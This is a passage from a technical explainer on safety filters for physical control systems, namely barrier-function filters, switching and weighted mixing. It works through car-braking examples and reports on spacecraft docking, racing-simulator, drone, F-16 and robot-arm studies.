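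The controls must also directly affect the margin's rate of change. If the car's margin were just the distance d, its rate of change would be −v, which no pedal can alter at that instant. Subtracting the stopping distance from d solves this. Ames and colleagues do the same for lane keeping, where the margin is the sideways distance left before the car leaves its lane, minus the distance it needs to stop drifting. Where no such formula is available, designers add conditions on how fast the margin's rate of change itself changes.

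A switching layer needs less information about the machine than an optimising filter does. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) puts both kinds of layer into one software package and lists what each requires. A switch needs a fallback controller and a model that predicts the next state. An optimising filter with a stored margin needs no fallback controller, but it needs derivatives of the margin and a model that separates the effect of the controls from everything else. A filter that has to simulate a fallback to find the safe set needs all of these. Working out the derivatives by hand is slow and error-prone, so the package computes them automatically.

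Predictive safety filters also look for the smallest change, but they plan further ahead. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) sets out the idea. In each cycle, the filter looks for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposal and ends somewhere safe, then carries out only the first command. Without a limit on how fast the margin may shrink, the filter's changes can be small but late. Suppose the car is 26 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with 0.1 seconds between checks. Holding speed for one cycle would use 2 m of road, and the margin is only 1 m. Braking at about 4 m/s² uses up exactly that margin, so the filter allows it. From the next cycle on, the car must brake fully to stop in time.

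### When no output is permitted

A layer has to send something to the brakes, but sometimes no output satisfies the rule. The example car avoids this problem because its margin is calculated from its own fallback, full braking. Full braking holds the margin constant, so the rule permits it everywhere in the safe set. Ames and colleagues cite a general result from another paper that if the margin is the worst value a fixed evasive manoeuvre would reach, then under mild conditions the rule always permits that manoeuvre.

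Other common margins lack this property. One rule for drivers is to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. Ames and colleagues began with this rule in an adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind other cars. For the stationary obstacle, the rule gives h = d − 1.8v, which reaches zero at 36 m for a car at 20 m/s. To stop that margin from shrinking, the car would have to brake at 20/1.8, or about 11 m/s². The brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², so no permitted output exists, even though the car needs only 25 m to stop. In their simulation, with a slower car ahead, the controller commanded acceleration and braking beyond the usual comfort limits. They then built a new margin that accounted for the limits on braking.

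*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) separates failures like this, which a better margin or a different constant can repair, from states where even maximum braking is not enough. It advises designers to find out which they face before adjusting anything. In its example of a vehicle that has to stay between two walls, retuning the constant restored a solution only temporarily.

Retuning γ may not help. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) examines linear systems that must keep out of an oval region, with no limit on control strength. If the rule has no solution somewhere in the safe set for one value of γ, the same is true for every other value. The paper also warns against testing several constraints one at a time, because each can have solutions even when no single control satisfies them all. For example, the obstacle might require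 the car to brake at 6 m/s² or more while a lorry close behind requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or less.

The common remedy is slack, which lets the program violate the safety constraint but adds a penalty for doing so. At 36 m, the cruise-control layer with slack would brake at 8 m/s² and record a violation, which is better than sending nothing. But *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that such methods no longer guarantee safety. The violation is also hard to interpret. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that slack may appear because the designer set the penalty too low, even though some output would have satisfied the constraint.

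A program can also return nothing because the calculation failed. A second attempt might succeed, so this calls for a different response than a lack of braking power does. For layers with one safety constraint and fixed limits on each control, *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) provides a direct test of whether a solution exists and a way to find it in a limited number of steps.

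### When the model is wrong

Like a switch, the rule depends on its model of the brakes. On the wet road described earlier, the brakes deliver at most 4 m/s², but the layer assumes 8. The car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s with last-resort switching and at about 12 m/s with γ = 2. With γ = 0.5, the layer intervenes early enough that the car avoids the obstacle, with less than a metre to spare. That result was not guaranteed, and the car would have crashed at a slightly higher speed, but acting early leaves more room for error than acting late.

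The rule can also help a system recover. If noise or a modelling error pushes the margin below zero, the condition dh/dt ≥ −γh requires the margin to rise, driving the system back into the safe set. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage of their method. It works only if the controls can increase the margin, and the example car's cannot. Full braking only holds the margin constant, so a car with a margin of −5 m keeps that margin until it crashes.

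It is more reliable to build the error into the rule. Abate and Coogan require the condition to hold for every disturbance within known bounds. If the disturbances fill a box or another shape with flat sides, checking the corners is enough to cover them all. For the car, the disturbance might be a downhill slope that cancels up to 1 m/s² of braking. The designer then bases the margin on 7 m/s² instead of 8 and assumes the steepest slope at all times. With γ = 0.5, the layer now starts to override a driver who holds 20 m/s at about 74 m instead of 65 m, even on level roads.

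Predictive filters have a similar weakness. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that small departures from the model can leave such a filter without a valid plan. They add a second optimisation problem that steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This second problem always has a solution because it lets the system break constraints temporarily.

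### When the closest output defeats the purpose

The program measures the distance between commands but has no information about what the operator is trying to do. For example, a driver who pulls out to overtake may need to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the layer holds acceleration at zero, it changes the command only slightly but leaves the driver stuck in the wrong lane.

Over time, small corrections can also trap a machine. Suppose a robot's controller always heads straight for its goal, which lies behind a wall with a door a few metres to one side. The filter removes only the part of each command that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall to the spot nearest the goal and stays there. If someone pushes it towards the door, it slides back. The filter itself has created a resting point that attracts the robot, a problem named in the title of *Control Barrier Function based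 Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). The robot is safe at the wall but never reaches its goal. Getting it to the door takes a planner, because the commands that lead there are very different from the controller's own.

### Switching and optimising filters in spacecraft docking

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues compared the two kinds of intervention on the same task in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021). In their simulation, one spacecraft starts 9.85 km from another and flies towards it under a controller that ignores the safety limits. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s at contact and rises by about 0.4 m/s for every 100 m of distance between the spacecraft. Speed along any axis is also limited to 10 m/s.

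A spacecraft test compared four safety layers. Two switched to a fallback, and two made the smallest permitted change to the output. Within each pair, one layer used a stored formula for the safe set and the other simulated a fallback five seconds ahead. All four kept the spacecraft within its limits. The two layers that made the smallest change began to act before the limit and never reached it, and their plots look identical. The switching layer with the stored formula held the spacecraft right at the limit, while the one that simulated its fallback switched rapidly back and forth.

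They also measured computing time, averaged over 100 simulations and expressed as a multiple of the fastest:

| Layer | Relative computing time |
|---|---|
| Switching, stored formula | 1.00 |
| Minimal change, stored formula | 3.25 |
| Switching, simulated fallback | 11.31 |
| Minimal change, simulated fallback | 13.33 |

Optimising more than triples the computing time when the layer has a formula for the safe set. When it has to simulate the fallback instead, optimising adds only 18%. The authors recommend switching where processors are slow or simulations have to run faster than real time. They recommend optimising for physical tests and operations, if the computer is fast enough, because it interferes less and handles several constraints at once better.

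The comparison may favour the switch with a stored formula more than a real mission would. Its fallback command was calculated to put the spacecraft exactly on the limit, so its output was unlikely to jump about. This switch also needed a ranking of the constraints for cases where the spacecraft broke two at once, whereas the optimising layers handled them together. Each plot shows a single run from the same starting point, and the paper does not report fuel use or docking time.

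### Eighty-three drivers in a racing simulator

Abrupt overrides may bother a human driver, which is not a concern with a spacecraft. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), a study by Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, compared a graded filter with last-resort switching in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Volunteers drove a BMW race car round the Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals, against one slower Mazda.

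Nobody has a formula for the safe set of a simulated race car, so the researchers trained a neural network for more than three weeks to estimate it. The network estimates how close the car would come to leaving the track or hitting the other car if it took a proposed action and the best fallback then took over. Both filters used this network as their monitor, so they differed only in how they intervened. The last-resort filter waited until the estimate reached zero before intervening. The graded filter chose an action close to the driver's that kept at least 70% of the estimate from one step to the next. (The paper calls this fraction γ, so a higher γ is stricter, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier car example.) At 30 steps a second, a reckless driver could still use up nearly all of the margin in a third of a second.

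According to the appendix, the graded filter tried 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the driver's input and the fallback's, and chose the permitted one nearest the driver's. Searching all possible inputs gave unsatisfactory safety because the search could encounter errors in the network's estimates. The filter that people drove with therefore made the smallest permitted change only among the candidates on that line. For example, if the fallback braked and steered left, the filter could not brake without also steering left.

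The researchers divided 83 people into three groups with similar driving experience: 29 had the graded filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no help. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with their group's filter, if any, then for another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told everyone, including the unassisted group, that they might receive help from an AI. Arrows on the screen showed when and how a filter was changing the driver's inputs.

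The study measured control by scaling steering, throttle and brake from −1 to 1 and calculating the distance between the driver's inputs and those the car received. The graded filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of driving time against 19.7%) but changed the inputs less (0.184 on average against 0.305). Drivers noticed the size of the changes more than their frequency. Those with the graded filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, whose sense of control fell between the first session and the second. The unassisted drivers felt most in control, but the difference between them and the graded group was not statistically significant.

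The graded filter also produced less jerk (sudden change in acceleration) and smaller jumps in the inputs, and its drivers rated the ride smoother. Part of this difference may come from the fallback rather than from switching itself, because the last-resort filter handed control to a network that nobody had trained to drive smoothly. The graded group was also significantly more satisfied than either of the other groups.

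Drivers with the graded filter had almost no accidents. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures overall, though not significantly fewer collisions. They also had fewer accidents than the last-resort group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter is at least as robust as the last-resort one. This is slightly too strong, because with so few accidents in either group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

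The last-resort group also rated its assistant significantly less predictable than the unassisted group rated its imaginary one. That result deserves little weight because the questionnaire asked about each quality twice, once positively and once negatively, and the two answers about predictability hardly agreed (a reliability score of 0.175, where 0.7 is the usual minimum).

The researchers chose the 70% setting after trying the filter themselves, then checked it by running a trained driving program for ten minutes at each of ten settings. Stricter settings made the ride smoother but changed the inputs more. The 70% setting scored best when they gave equal weight to jerk, jumps in the inputs and the size of the filter's changes. With other weights, a different setting could score best.

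### Whether drivers come to depend on the filter

The third session of the racing study removed the filters to test for over-reliance, and the appendix reports the lap times. The unassisted drivers got faster each session. Both groups with filters were fastest in the second session, and the graded group was the only one to average under three minutes. In the third session, both filter groups slowed down and were slightly slower than the unassisted drivers. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they justify a longer study but are not evidence of harm.

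A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) asked 66 people to steer a simulated robot through a maze with a joystick, once with a minimal-modification layer and once without. The layer chose the acceleration closest to the user's that kept the robot inside a precomputed safe set. It had no equivalent of γ, so it corrected people only when their input would have taken the robot out of that set at the next step.

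Nobody crashed with the layer on. Participants also finished faster, even though the researchers counted only collision-free driving in the unassisted runs. One participant said they drove slowly and took detours without help, but took shorter, more aggressive routes with it. With the layer on, participants agreed more strongly that the robot followed their actions accurately, although the layer was changing some of those actions. The study did not include a switching layer for comparison, so it cannot show how much of these results came from keeping the changes small and how much from having any protection.

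Half the participants drove with the layer first and then without it. They took longer on the unassisted run than people who had started unassisted, even though they had already practiced in the same maze for a full session.

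## Mixing the operator's output with the safe one by weight

Weighted mixing averages the primary output with the safe fallback and gives the fallback a larger share as the danger grows:

u = (1 − λ)·primary + λ·fallback.

The override weight λ is the fallback's share. At λ = 0 the operator has full control, and at λ = 1 the fallback does. A common formula ties the weight to the safety margin:

λ = exp(−βh),

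with λ fixed at 1 if the margin is negative. Far inside the safe set the weight is close to zero, so the layer changes almost nothing. At the edge, where h = 0, the weight is 1. The designer chooses the constant β (beta). A large β delays the handover until the system is close to the edge, and a small β spreads it out.

The layer needs only the margin and the fallback's command, which it averages with the operator's. It does not have to solve an optimisation problem or work out how each control affects the margin.

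Suppose β is 0.1 per metre. The example car is travelling at 20 m/s and the fallback brakes at 8 m/s². The table shows the acceleration the car receives from three drivers, with braking as a negative number.

| Distance | Margin h | Weight λ | Driver holds speed | Driver accelerates at 3 m/s² | Driver brakes at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 0.02 | −0.1 | +2.8 | −5.1 |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0.14 | −1.1 | +1.5 | −5.4 |
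| 35 m | 10 m | 0.37 | −2.9 | −1.0 | −6.1 |
| 30 m | 5 m | 0.61 | −4.9 | −3.7 | −6.8 |
| 25 m | 0 m | 1 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

If a driver approaches from far away and keeps trying to hold the car's current speed, the braking builds smoothly. It reaches 4 m/s² at 25 m from the obstacle, where last-resort switching would only be starting, and peaks at about 7.3 m/s². The car stops 0.9 m short.

The last column shows a drawback of mixing that minimal modification does not have. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² from 45 m needs no help, but the mix brakes harder anyway. The driver in the previous section who planned to brake at a steady 4 m/s² from 52 m and stop 2 m from the obstacle would now stop about 10 m from it, unless they noticed the extra braking and eased off. The mix barely changes a safe output when the margin is large, but changes it more when the margin is small.

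### Why the fallback's full weight at the edge is enough

*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that the mix keeps the system safe. The fallback alone keeps the system inside the safe set from any point in it. The margin h changes continuously, so the system cannot leave the set without h passing through 0. At h = 0, the fallback's weight λ is 1, so the mixed output equals the fallback's and keeps the system in the set.

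The car's margin shows this in one line. If the driver asks for an acceleration p, putting the mixed output into the earlier formula for the margin gives

dh/dt = −v(1 − λ)(1 + p/8).

As the weight λ rises, the factor (1 − λ) slows the loss of margin, and at λ = 1 the loss stops. This holds for any p, so the proof doesn't depend on the driver's skill or intentions.

The guarantee holds for any weight β that changes without jumps and equals 1 at the edge, so the choice of β affects only comfort and freedom. The fallback's own command must not jump either. A fallback that turns whichever way is shorter can jump, because a tiny change of heading can reverse its command. The designer has to make such a fallback keep turning in the direction it first selects.

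As with the other rules, the guarantee fails if the model is wrong, as it is on the wet road.

### Extra margin for a layer that acts in steps

A computer updates the weight at intervals and holds the output constant in between, so the system can cross h = 0 without being exactly there at any update.

Suppose the designer wants a late handover and sets β to 1 per metre, with updates every 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 20 m/s with 1 m of margin. The layer calculates a weight of 0.37 and brakes at 2.9 m/s² until the next update. By then the car has used up 1.26 m of margin and is 0.26 m outside the safe set. The layer then brakes fully, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

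One remedy is to subtract from h the most margin the car could lose before the next update. For a driver who holds 20 m/s, that is 2 m, so the fallback gets full control at a margin of 2 m instead of zero. A driver who may accelerate needs a larger allowance. A smaller β also helps. At 0.1 per metre, a driver holding 20 m/s loses at most about a fifth of the remaining margin per update, so the car never jumps past the edge.

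Faster updates also reduce the problem. The layer in the drone study ran 400 times a second, so even at its top speed of 104 km/h the drone moved only about 7 cm between updates.

### A racing drone at 104 km/h

Singletary's team chose mixing because a racing drone can carry little computing power. At each update, their filter simulated the fallback, which slows the drone to a hover, and calculated the margin from the result. Each update took about a third of a millisecond on a 10-gram microcontroller. In a simulated pendulum test, mixing was about ten times faster to compute than an optimising filter.

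The drone had to stay inside an invisible box. In one test, the pilot flew at a wall of the box at 104 km/h and kept trying to fly through it. The drone began to brake 15 m away and came no closer than 1.7 m. In another, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 m, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell, reached 60 km/h, and stopped 1.8 m above the ground. In four more flights, the pilot challenged the limits two to four times each. The drone never left the box, and the fallback's weight never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control.

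With the first version of the filter, the drone tended to get stuck near the wall. If the fallback only stops the drone, its weight stays close to 1 there, and the pilot has too little influence to fly away. The example car has the same problem, because it stops 0.9 m from the obstacle with a fallback weight of 0.92, so the layer keeps the brakes on even if the driver selects reverse. Singletary and colleagues solved this by making the fallback move the drone a short distance back from the wall, which restores the margin and gives the pilot control again.

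They also divided the margin by the speed towards the wall:

λ = exp(−βh/v).

A fixed β that gives early enough braking at high speed causes too much intervention at low speed. For the car, the new formula with β = 2 per second gives the same weights at 20 m/s as the old one. But at 5 m/s with 10 m of margin, the car brakes at 2.9 m/s² under the old formula and at only 0.15 m/s² under the new one.

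A follow-up by Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers*, replaced the simple stop with manoeuvres specified in advance, which gave the pilot more room.

### An F-16 whose pilot attacks the limits

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same method on a crewed jet in September 2024. The team flew the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to try out new flight software, with the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. The layer, called Guardrails, can supervise a human or an AI pilot, but a human was flying in these tests.

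The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. In each cycle, the layer simulated the turn and checked whether the jet could complete it without crossing a boundary on the map or leaving its permitted altitude range. The model of the jet had eight state variables, too many for a stored grid to handle. The model treated the jet as a point and ignored wind.

The team told the pilot to attack the limits and completed 14 test points over five flights. They count all 14 as successes, but so few tests are weak evidence about rare failures.

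**Altitude.** The jet had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and then to descend below the lower one, but the jet stayed within both limits and the weight stayed below 1. When the pilot turned away from a limit, the weight dropped quickly and the jet responded normally.

The pilot flew straight at a boundary on the map that the jet was not allowed to cross. The layer gradually banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For the next 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary, but the jet hardly responded because the weight on the safe output was close to 1, which left the pilot with almost no control.

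**Load.** The pilot pulled hard on the stick, commanding far more than the limit of 4 g (four times the force of gravity). Instead of mixing, the layer cut the command off at 4 g, the closest permitted value, which is a simple form of minimal modification. The measured load still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the jet's controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. The team says that a buffer or a better model would remove these overshoots.

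One test involved several limits at once. The pilot banked 75 degrees towards the line with the nose down, and the jet reached the altitude floor at about the same time. The pilot then pulled up hard, and the layer allowed the climb but held the load command to 4 g. In another test, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot repeatedly flew at the line.

The layer enforced only the limits its designers had included. Airspeed was not one of them, and the model left out changes in speed, so the layer did not prevent the jet from losing speed rapidly in some tests. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wings and the airflow.

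### Less bouncing or more control for the pilot

The mix itself also had two problems in the altitude tests. The layer started taking control from the pilot relatively far from the floor, earlier than necessary. When the pilot kept pushing down at the floor, the jet bounced gently up and down for most of a minute.

Singletary and colleagues attribute the bouncing to the changing weight. As the jet nears the floor, the fallback's output gets more weight and pushes the jet up. This restores some margin, so the pilot's input gets more weight and pushes the jet down again. The example car cannot bounce because its brakes can't push it backwards. But the drone study showed that a fallback often needs to move away from the edge, because otherwise the operator gets stuck there.

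The team describes two ways to reduce the bouncing. The weight could rise more sharply near the limit, so that the fallback flies the jet almost alone there, or the fallback could push back harder. Both would leave the pilot with less control near the limit. The team decided that the pilot's control mattered more and accepted the bouncing. That seems reasonable for a test pilot exploring the limit on purpose. Passengers might prefer the opposite trade-off, and so might engineers supervising an AI pilot that has no need to feel in control.

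Part of the trouble comes from using a fixed formula for the weight. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, instead calculate the smallest weight that satisfies a barrier constraint, the limit on how fast the margin may shrink. For a driver who holds speed, the mix changes the margin at −v(1 − λ), and the constraint requires this to be at least −γh. The smallest weight is therefore

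λ = 1 − γh/v, or zero if that is negative.

With γ = 2 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, this is 1 − 0.1h, compared with exp(−0.1h) for the fixed formula:

| Margin h | Smallest sufficient weight | Weight from exp(−0.1h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10 m | 0 | 0.37 |
| 5 m | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0 m | 1 | 1 |

The fixed formula takes more control than this constraint requires, except at the edge, where it takes exactly what is required. With a single pedal, the smallest weight that meets the constraint gives the same braking as minimal modification. With several controls the results can differ, because a mix can only produce outputs on the straight line between the operator's command and the fallback's. The graded filter in the Silverstone racing study had the same restriction.

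Van Wijk and colleagues simulated a simple vehicle with a fallback that pushes backwards and a primary controller that always pushes towards the limit. The vehicle oscillated at the edge under the fixed formula but not under the smallest-weight rule. This seems to conflict with the drone paper's pendulum test, in which the optimising filter oscillated and the mix did not. Singletary and colleagues attributed that oscillation to numerical errors in solving the optimisation problem when they set the filter to allow a fast approach. Van Wijk's team calculates the smallest weight with a formula, so their layer does not need a solver, but it does need derivatives of the margin, which the fixed formula avoids. Their results come from simulations, including one of a fixed-wing aircraft. The F-16 team cites the work as an early step towards less bouncing.

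### When the average of two safe outputs is unsafe

A pole stands straight ahead of a car. The driver steers left to pass it and the automatic system steers right. Either command alone would avoid the pole, but an equal mix of the two drives the car into it.

Pete Trautman, a robotics researcher, made this objection to weighted mixing in general. Suppose the car is 1.8 m wide and the pole 0.2 m thick, so the car's centre must pass at least 1 m from the pole's centre. The driver's path passes 2 m to the left and the automatic path 2 m to the right. If the automatic path has weight λ, the mixed path passes at −2 + 4λ metres, counting left as negative, so the car hits the pole for every λ between 0.25 and 0.75.

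The other weights avoid the pole but cause other problems. Above 0.75, the car passes on the right, overriding a driver who had chosen a safe route. Below 0.25, the car passes on the driver's chosen side but closer to the pole than it would without assistance. At a weight of 0.2, the gap shrinks from 1 m to 0.2 m. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) argues that no rule can set the weight well in such a case. In his mathematical model, averaging gives the best result when the operator and the automatic system each have one good option, but not in general when either has several.

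He proposes keeping a list of routes, each with a probability, and choosing the one that best balances safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. At the pole, the system would calculate that passing on the left is nearly as good as passing on the right, detect that the driver is going left, and help steer that way. Averaging fails because the automatic system picks one route before taking the driver's into account.

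An obvious fix for averaging is to add a guard that ignores unsafe human commands. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, gives an example where this works. An inattentive driver looks up, panics and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. Averaging would produce a smaller swerve that is still dangerous, whereas the guard ignores the command. The same guard fails when the car has to merge into heavy traffic. The driver makes eye contact with another driver and can tell that a gap will open, but the automatic system finds no route that meets its safety threshold, so the car never moves.

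Switching does not avoid the disagreement either, since it picks either left or right. Trautman suggests that such disagreements may partly explain why autopilots sometimes confuse pilots.

His alternative is less well supported than his criticism. The 2015 paper notes that it includes no experiments, and the 2016 paper relies on illustrated thought experiments. The merging example also assumes the system rates a route through the gap as unlikely but possible. If that route is not on the system's list, the system will ignore the driver just as the guard does.

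### Why the F-16 proof survives this objection

Averaging two safe outputs gives a safe output when the safe outputs form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. For example, if braking at 6 m/s² and braking at 8 m/s² are both safe, so is braking at 7 m/s². The safe combinations of several controls under a barrier constraint also form a convex set if each control affects the margin's rate of change in proportion to its value. The safe routes round a pole do not, because the average of a route to the left and a route to the right can hit the pole.

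The proof behind the F-16 tests requires only a margin that is correct for the current state and a fallback that has full control when the margin reaches zero. The pilot's output doesn't have to be safe. The set of permitted outputs doesn't have to be convex either, because the proof doesn't rely on the average of two safe outputs being safe.

In the pole example, suppose the fallback always passes on the right, and the margin is the room it would have to spare if it took control now. As the driver steers left, passing on the right gets harder, so the margin shrinks and the fallback's weight rises. The mixed command may briefly point straight at the pole, but this does no harm while the fallback can still get round it. If the margin falls to zero, the fallback takes over with just enough room to pass.

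The car is safe, but a driver who had picked a good route ends up on the other side of the pole. The proof therefore addresses Trautman's point about collisions but not his point about needless disagreement.

Convexity does matter in one limited way, because the machine must be able to carry out the mixed command. Van Wijk and colleagues note that this is guaranteed if the set of possible commands is convex. The set is convex for a jet whose roll rate can take any value between two limits.

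### Mixing probabilities instead of commands

Picking one of the commands at random, as in the earlier wheelchair example, avoids the pole problem because it never produces a command in between. This also works for choosing a language model's next word.

Safety then becomes a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state, and a mixed strategy can still exceed that limit. In an example from Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, a strategy that takes the riskier option at each of two steps reaches a bad state with probability 0.36. The safest strategy does so with probability 0.16, and the limit is 0.21. An equal mix at each step gives 0.25, which exceeds the limit even though the safest strategy meets it. Jansen and colleagues therefore design the automatic strategy so that the mixed strategy meets the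 limit while changing the person's choices as little as possible. The guarantee holds only if people behave as they did in the data from which the researchers built the model of the human.

### Weights that depend on confidence

Most mixing in robotics is meant to help the operator rather than to prevent harm, so the weight is set differently. For example, a person steers a robot arm towards a table with a cup and a bottle on it. The robot estimates which one the person wants, works out how to reach it, and mixes its own command with the person's. The more confident it is about the goal, the more weight its command gets. The roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa gave this approach its standard form and called it policy blending.

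*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out that choosing the weight is usually harder than writing the formula, because the right weight depends on the task, the person's skill and preferences, and the robot's uncertainty. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes two ways to choose it badly. The robot helps only when it is very confident if the weight is too timid, and takes control from the person based on a noisy estimate if the weight is too aggressive.

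The robot's confidence can also be misplaced. Suppose the person wants a spoon, which is not on the robot's list of possible goals. The movements fit the cup badly and the bottle even worse, so the cup gets a high probability and the robot helps with the wrong task. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) addresses this by separately measuring how well the most likely goal explains the person's movements. If it explains them poorly, the person keeps control.

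The person usually cannot see what the robot has inferred, which makes such mistakes harder to correct. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) examines displays that draw a box around the robot's current target, or around every candidate, with each candidate's score shown.

These weights suit assistance, but some of them would be dangerous in a safety layer. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's weight at 0.8 so that the person always has some control. That cap would break the safety proof for the example car. If the driver tried to hold 20 m/s at the edge of the safe set, the car would brake at only 6.4 m/s², and the margin would keep falling by 4 m every second.

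*BlenDAgger* (2026), a method that lets people correct a robot while it learns, gives the person more control when their command differs from the robot's, when they push the controls hard, or when the robot is uncertain. This makes sense when the person is teaching the robot. In the car, the driver whose command differs most from braking is the one accelerating towards the obstacle, so the same rule would weaken the fallback when it is most needed.

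### Adding safety constraints to the mix

Recent designs separate the two jobs. A confidence-based weight determines whose intentions the machine follows, and constraints determine what it may do.

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by a team at Amazon in which 20 people used a remote robot arm to pick items out of a box. The system used each person's joystick movements and gaze to estimate which of six items they wanted. It weighted the person's command by the entropy of that estimate, a measure of uncertainty scaled from 0, when the system is sure, to 1, when all items are equally likely. The rest of the weight went to moving towards the likely items. If one item has a probability of 90% and the other five have 2% each, the person's command gets a weight of 0.27.

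The system searched for a path that best satisfied both aims while keeping a minimum distance from obstacles, rather than averaging two finished commands, so it could not return an unsafe midpoint if its model of the scene was right. People took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two earlier methods based on distance, and used at least 60% less joystick input. They felt about as much in control as with the better of the earlier methods. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the researchers had to choose the slower method's settings themselves. All six items were on the system's list, so the study did not test the spoon problem.

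*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) mixes the commands first, then applies a barrier constraint when converting the result into joint movements. The constraint comes after the mixing because, as Trautman argued, two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one in a cluttered space. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to follow a path through a frame, and the path was designed to clip the frame's edges. The arm averaged 44 collisions per run with no obstacle avoidance, 19 with only a penalty for collisions, and 17 with the barrier constraint. The constraint made contacts shorter and shallower but did not eliminate them. The paper attributes the remaining violations partly to updating the arm's position in steps, which also let the example car slip past the edge of its safe set.

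*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) ties its constraints to a simulated pilot who gets no assistance, so that faulty assistance cannot shift them.

Guler's team also asked ten people to move cubes with a simulated arm in virtual reality, with and without mixing. Mixing without the barrier constraint tended to increase collisions compared with no mixing. Adding the constraint reduced them, but collisions were fewest with the constraint and no mixing. Guler and colleagues treat these differences as trends because the group was so small. Some participants liked having no assistance best, and others liked mixing with the constraint best.

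## How strongly to intervene when the danger is uncertain

The rules described so far assume that the safety margin is known. Often the monitor has only a probability. Suppose the example car's camera picks up a dark patch on the road ahead, which may be a broken-down car or the shadow of a bridge. If it is a car, the fallback (full braking) is the right output, and if it is a shadow, the driver's own output is right. How far the layer should move from the driver's output towards the fallback depends on the probability p that the fallback is right, and on how the harm from a mistake grows with the size of the mistake.

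### When a partial override is the best choice

Let λ be the override weight, as in weighted mixing, and D the distance between the driver's output and the fallback's. The mixed output is off by (1 − λ)D if the fallback is right and by λD if the driver is right.

Suppose the loss grows with the square of the error. The expected loss is then

p(1 − λ)²D² + (1 − p)λ²D².

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives p(1 − λ) = (1 − p)λ, so λ = p. The best output is the average of the two outputs, weighted by their probabilities. With p = 0.3 and a driver who holds speed, the car should brake at 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 m/s². The expected loss is 0.21D², compared with 0.3D² for leaving the driver alone and 0.7D² for braking fully. Partial braking has the lowest expected loss, even though it is somewhat wrong in either case, because squaring makes one large error worse than two errors of half the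 size.

If the loss grows only in proportion to the error, the expected loss is

p(1 − λ)D + (1 − p)λD = D[p + (1 − 2p)λ].

This is a straight line in λ, so its lowest point is at one end and mixing never beats the better of the two extremes. The layer should leave the driver alone if p is below one half and override completely if p is above it.

A complete switch is also better when the outputs in between are themselves dangerous, like the averaged path that hit the pole in the previous section. This can happen even when the only choice is how hard to brake. Say the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a railway crossing 50 m ahead as the warning lights start to flash. Full braking stops it well short, and holding speed takes it over the rails in about three seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² stops it on the rails, so that is never the best choice, whatever the value of p.

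So the argument between binary and graded override is partly about how loss grows with the size of an error. A partial override can be best only if the loss curve bends upward somewhere, so that the last part of an error adds more loss than the first.

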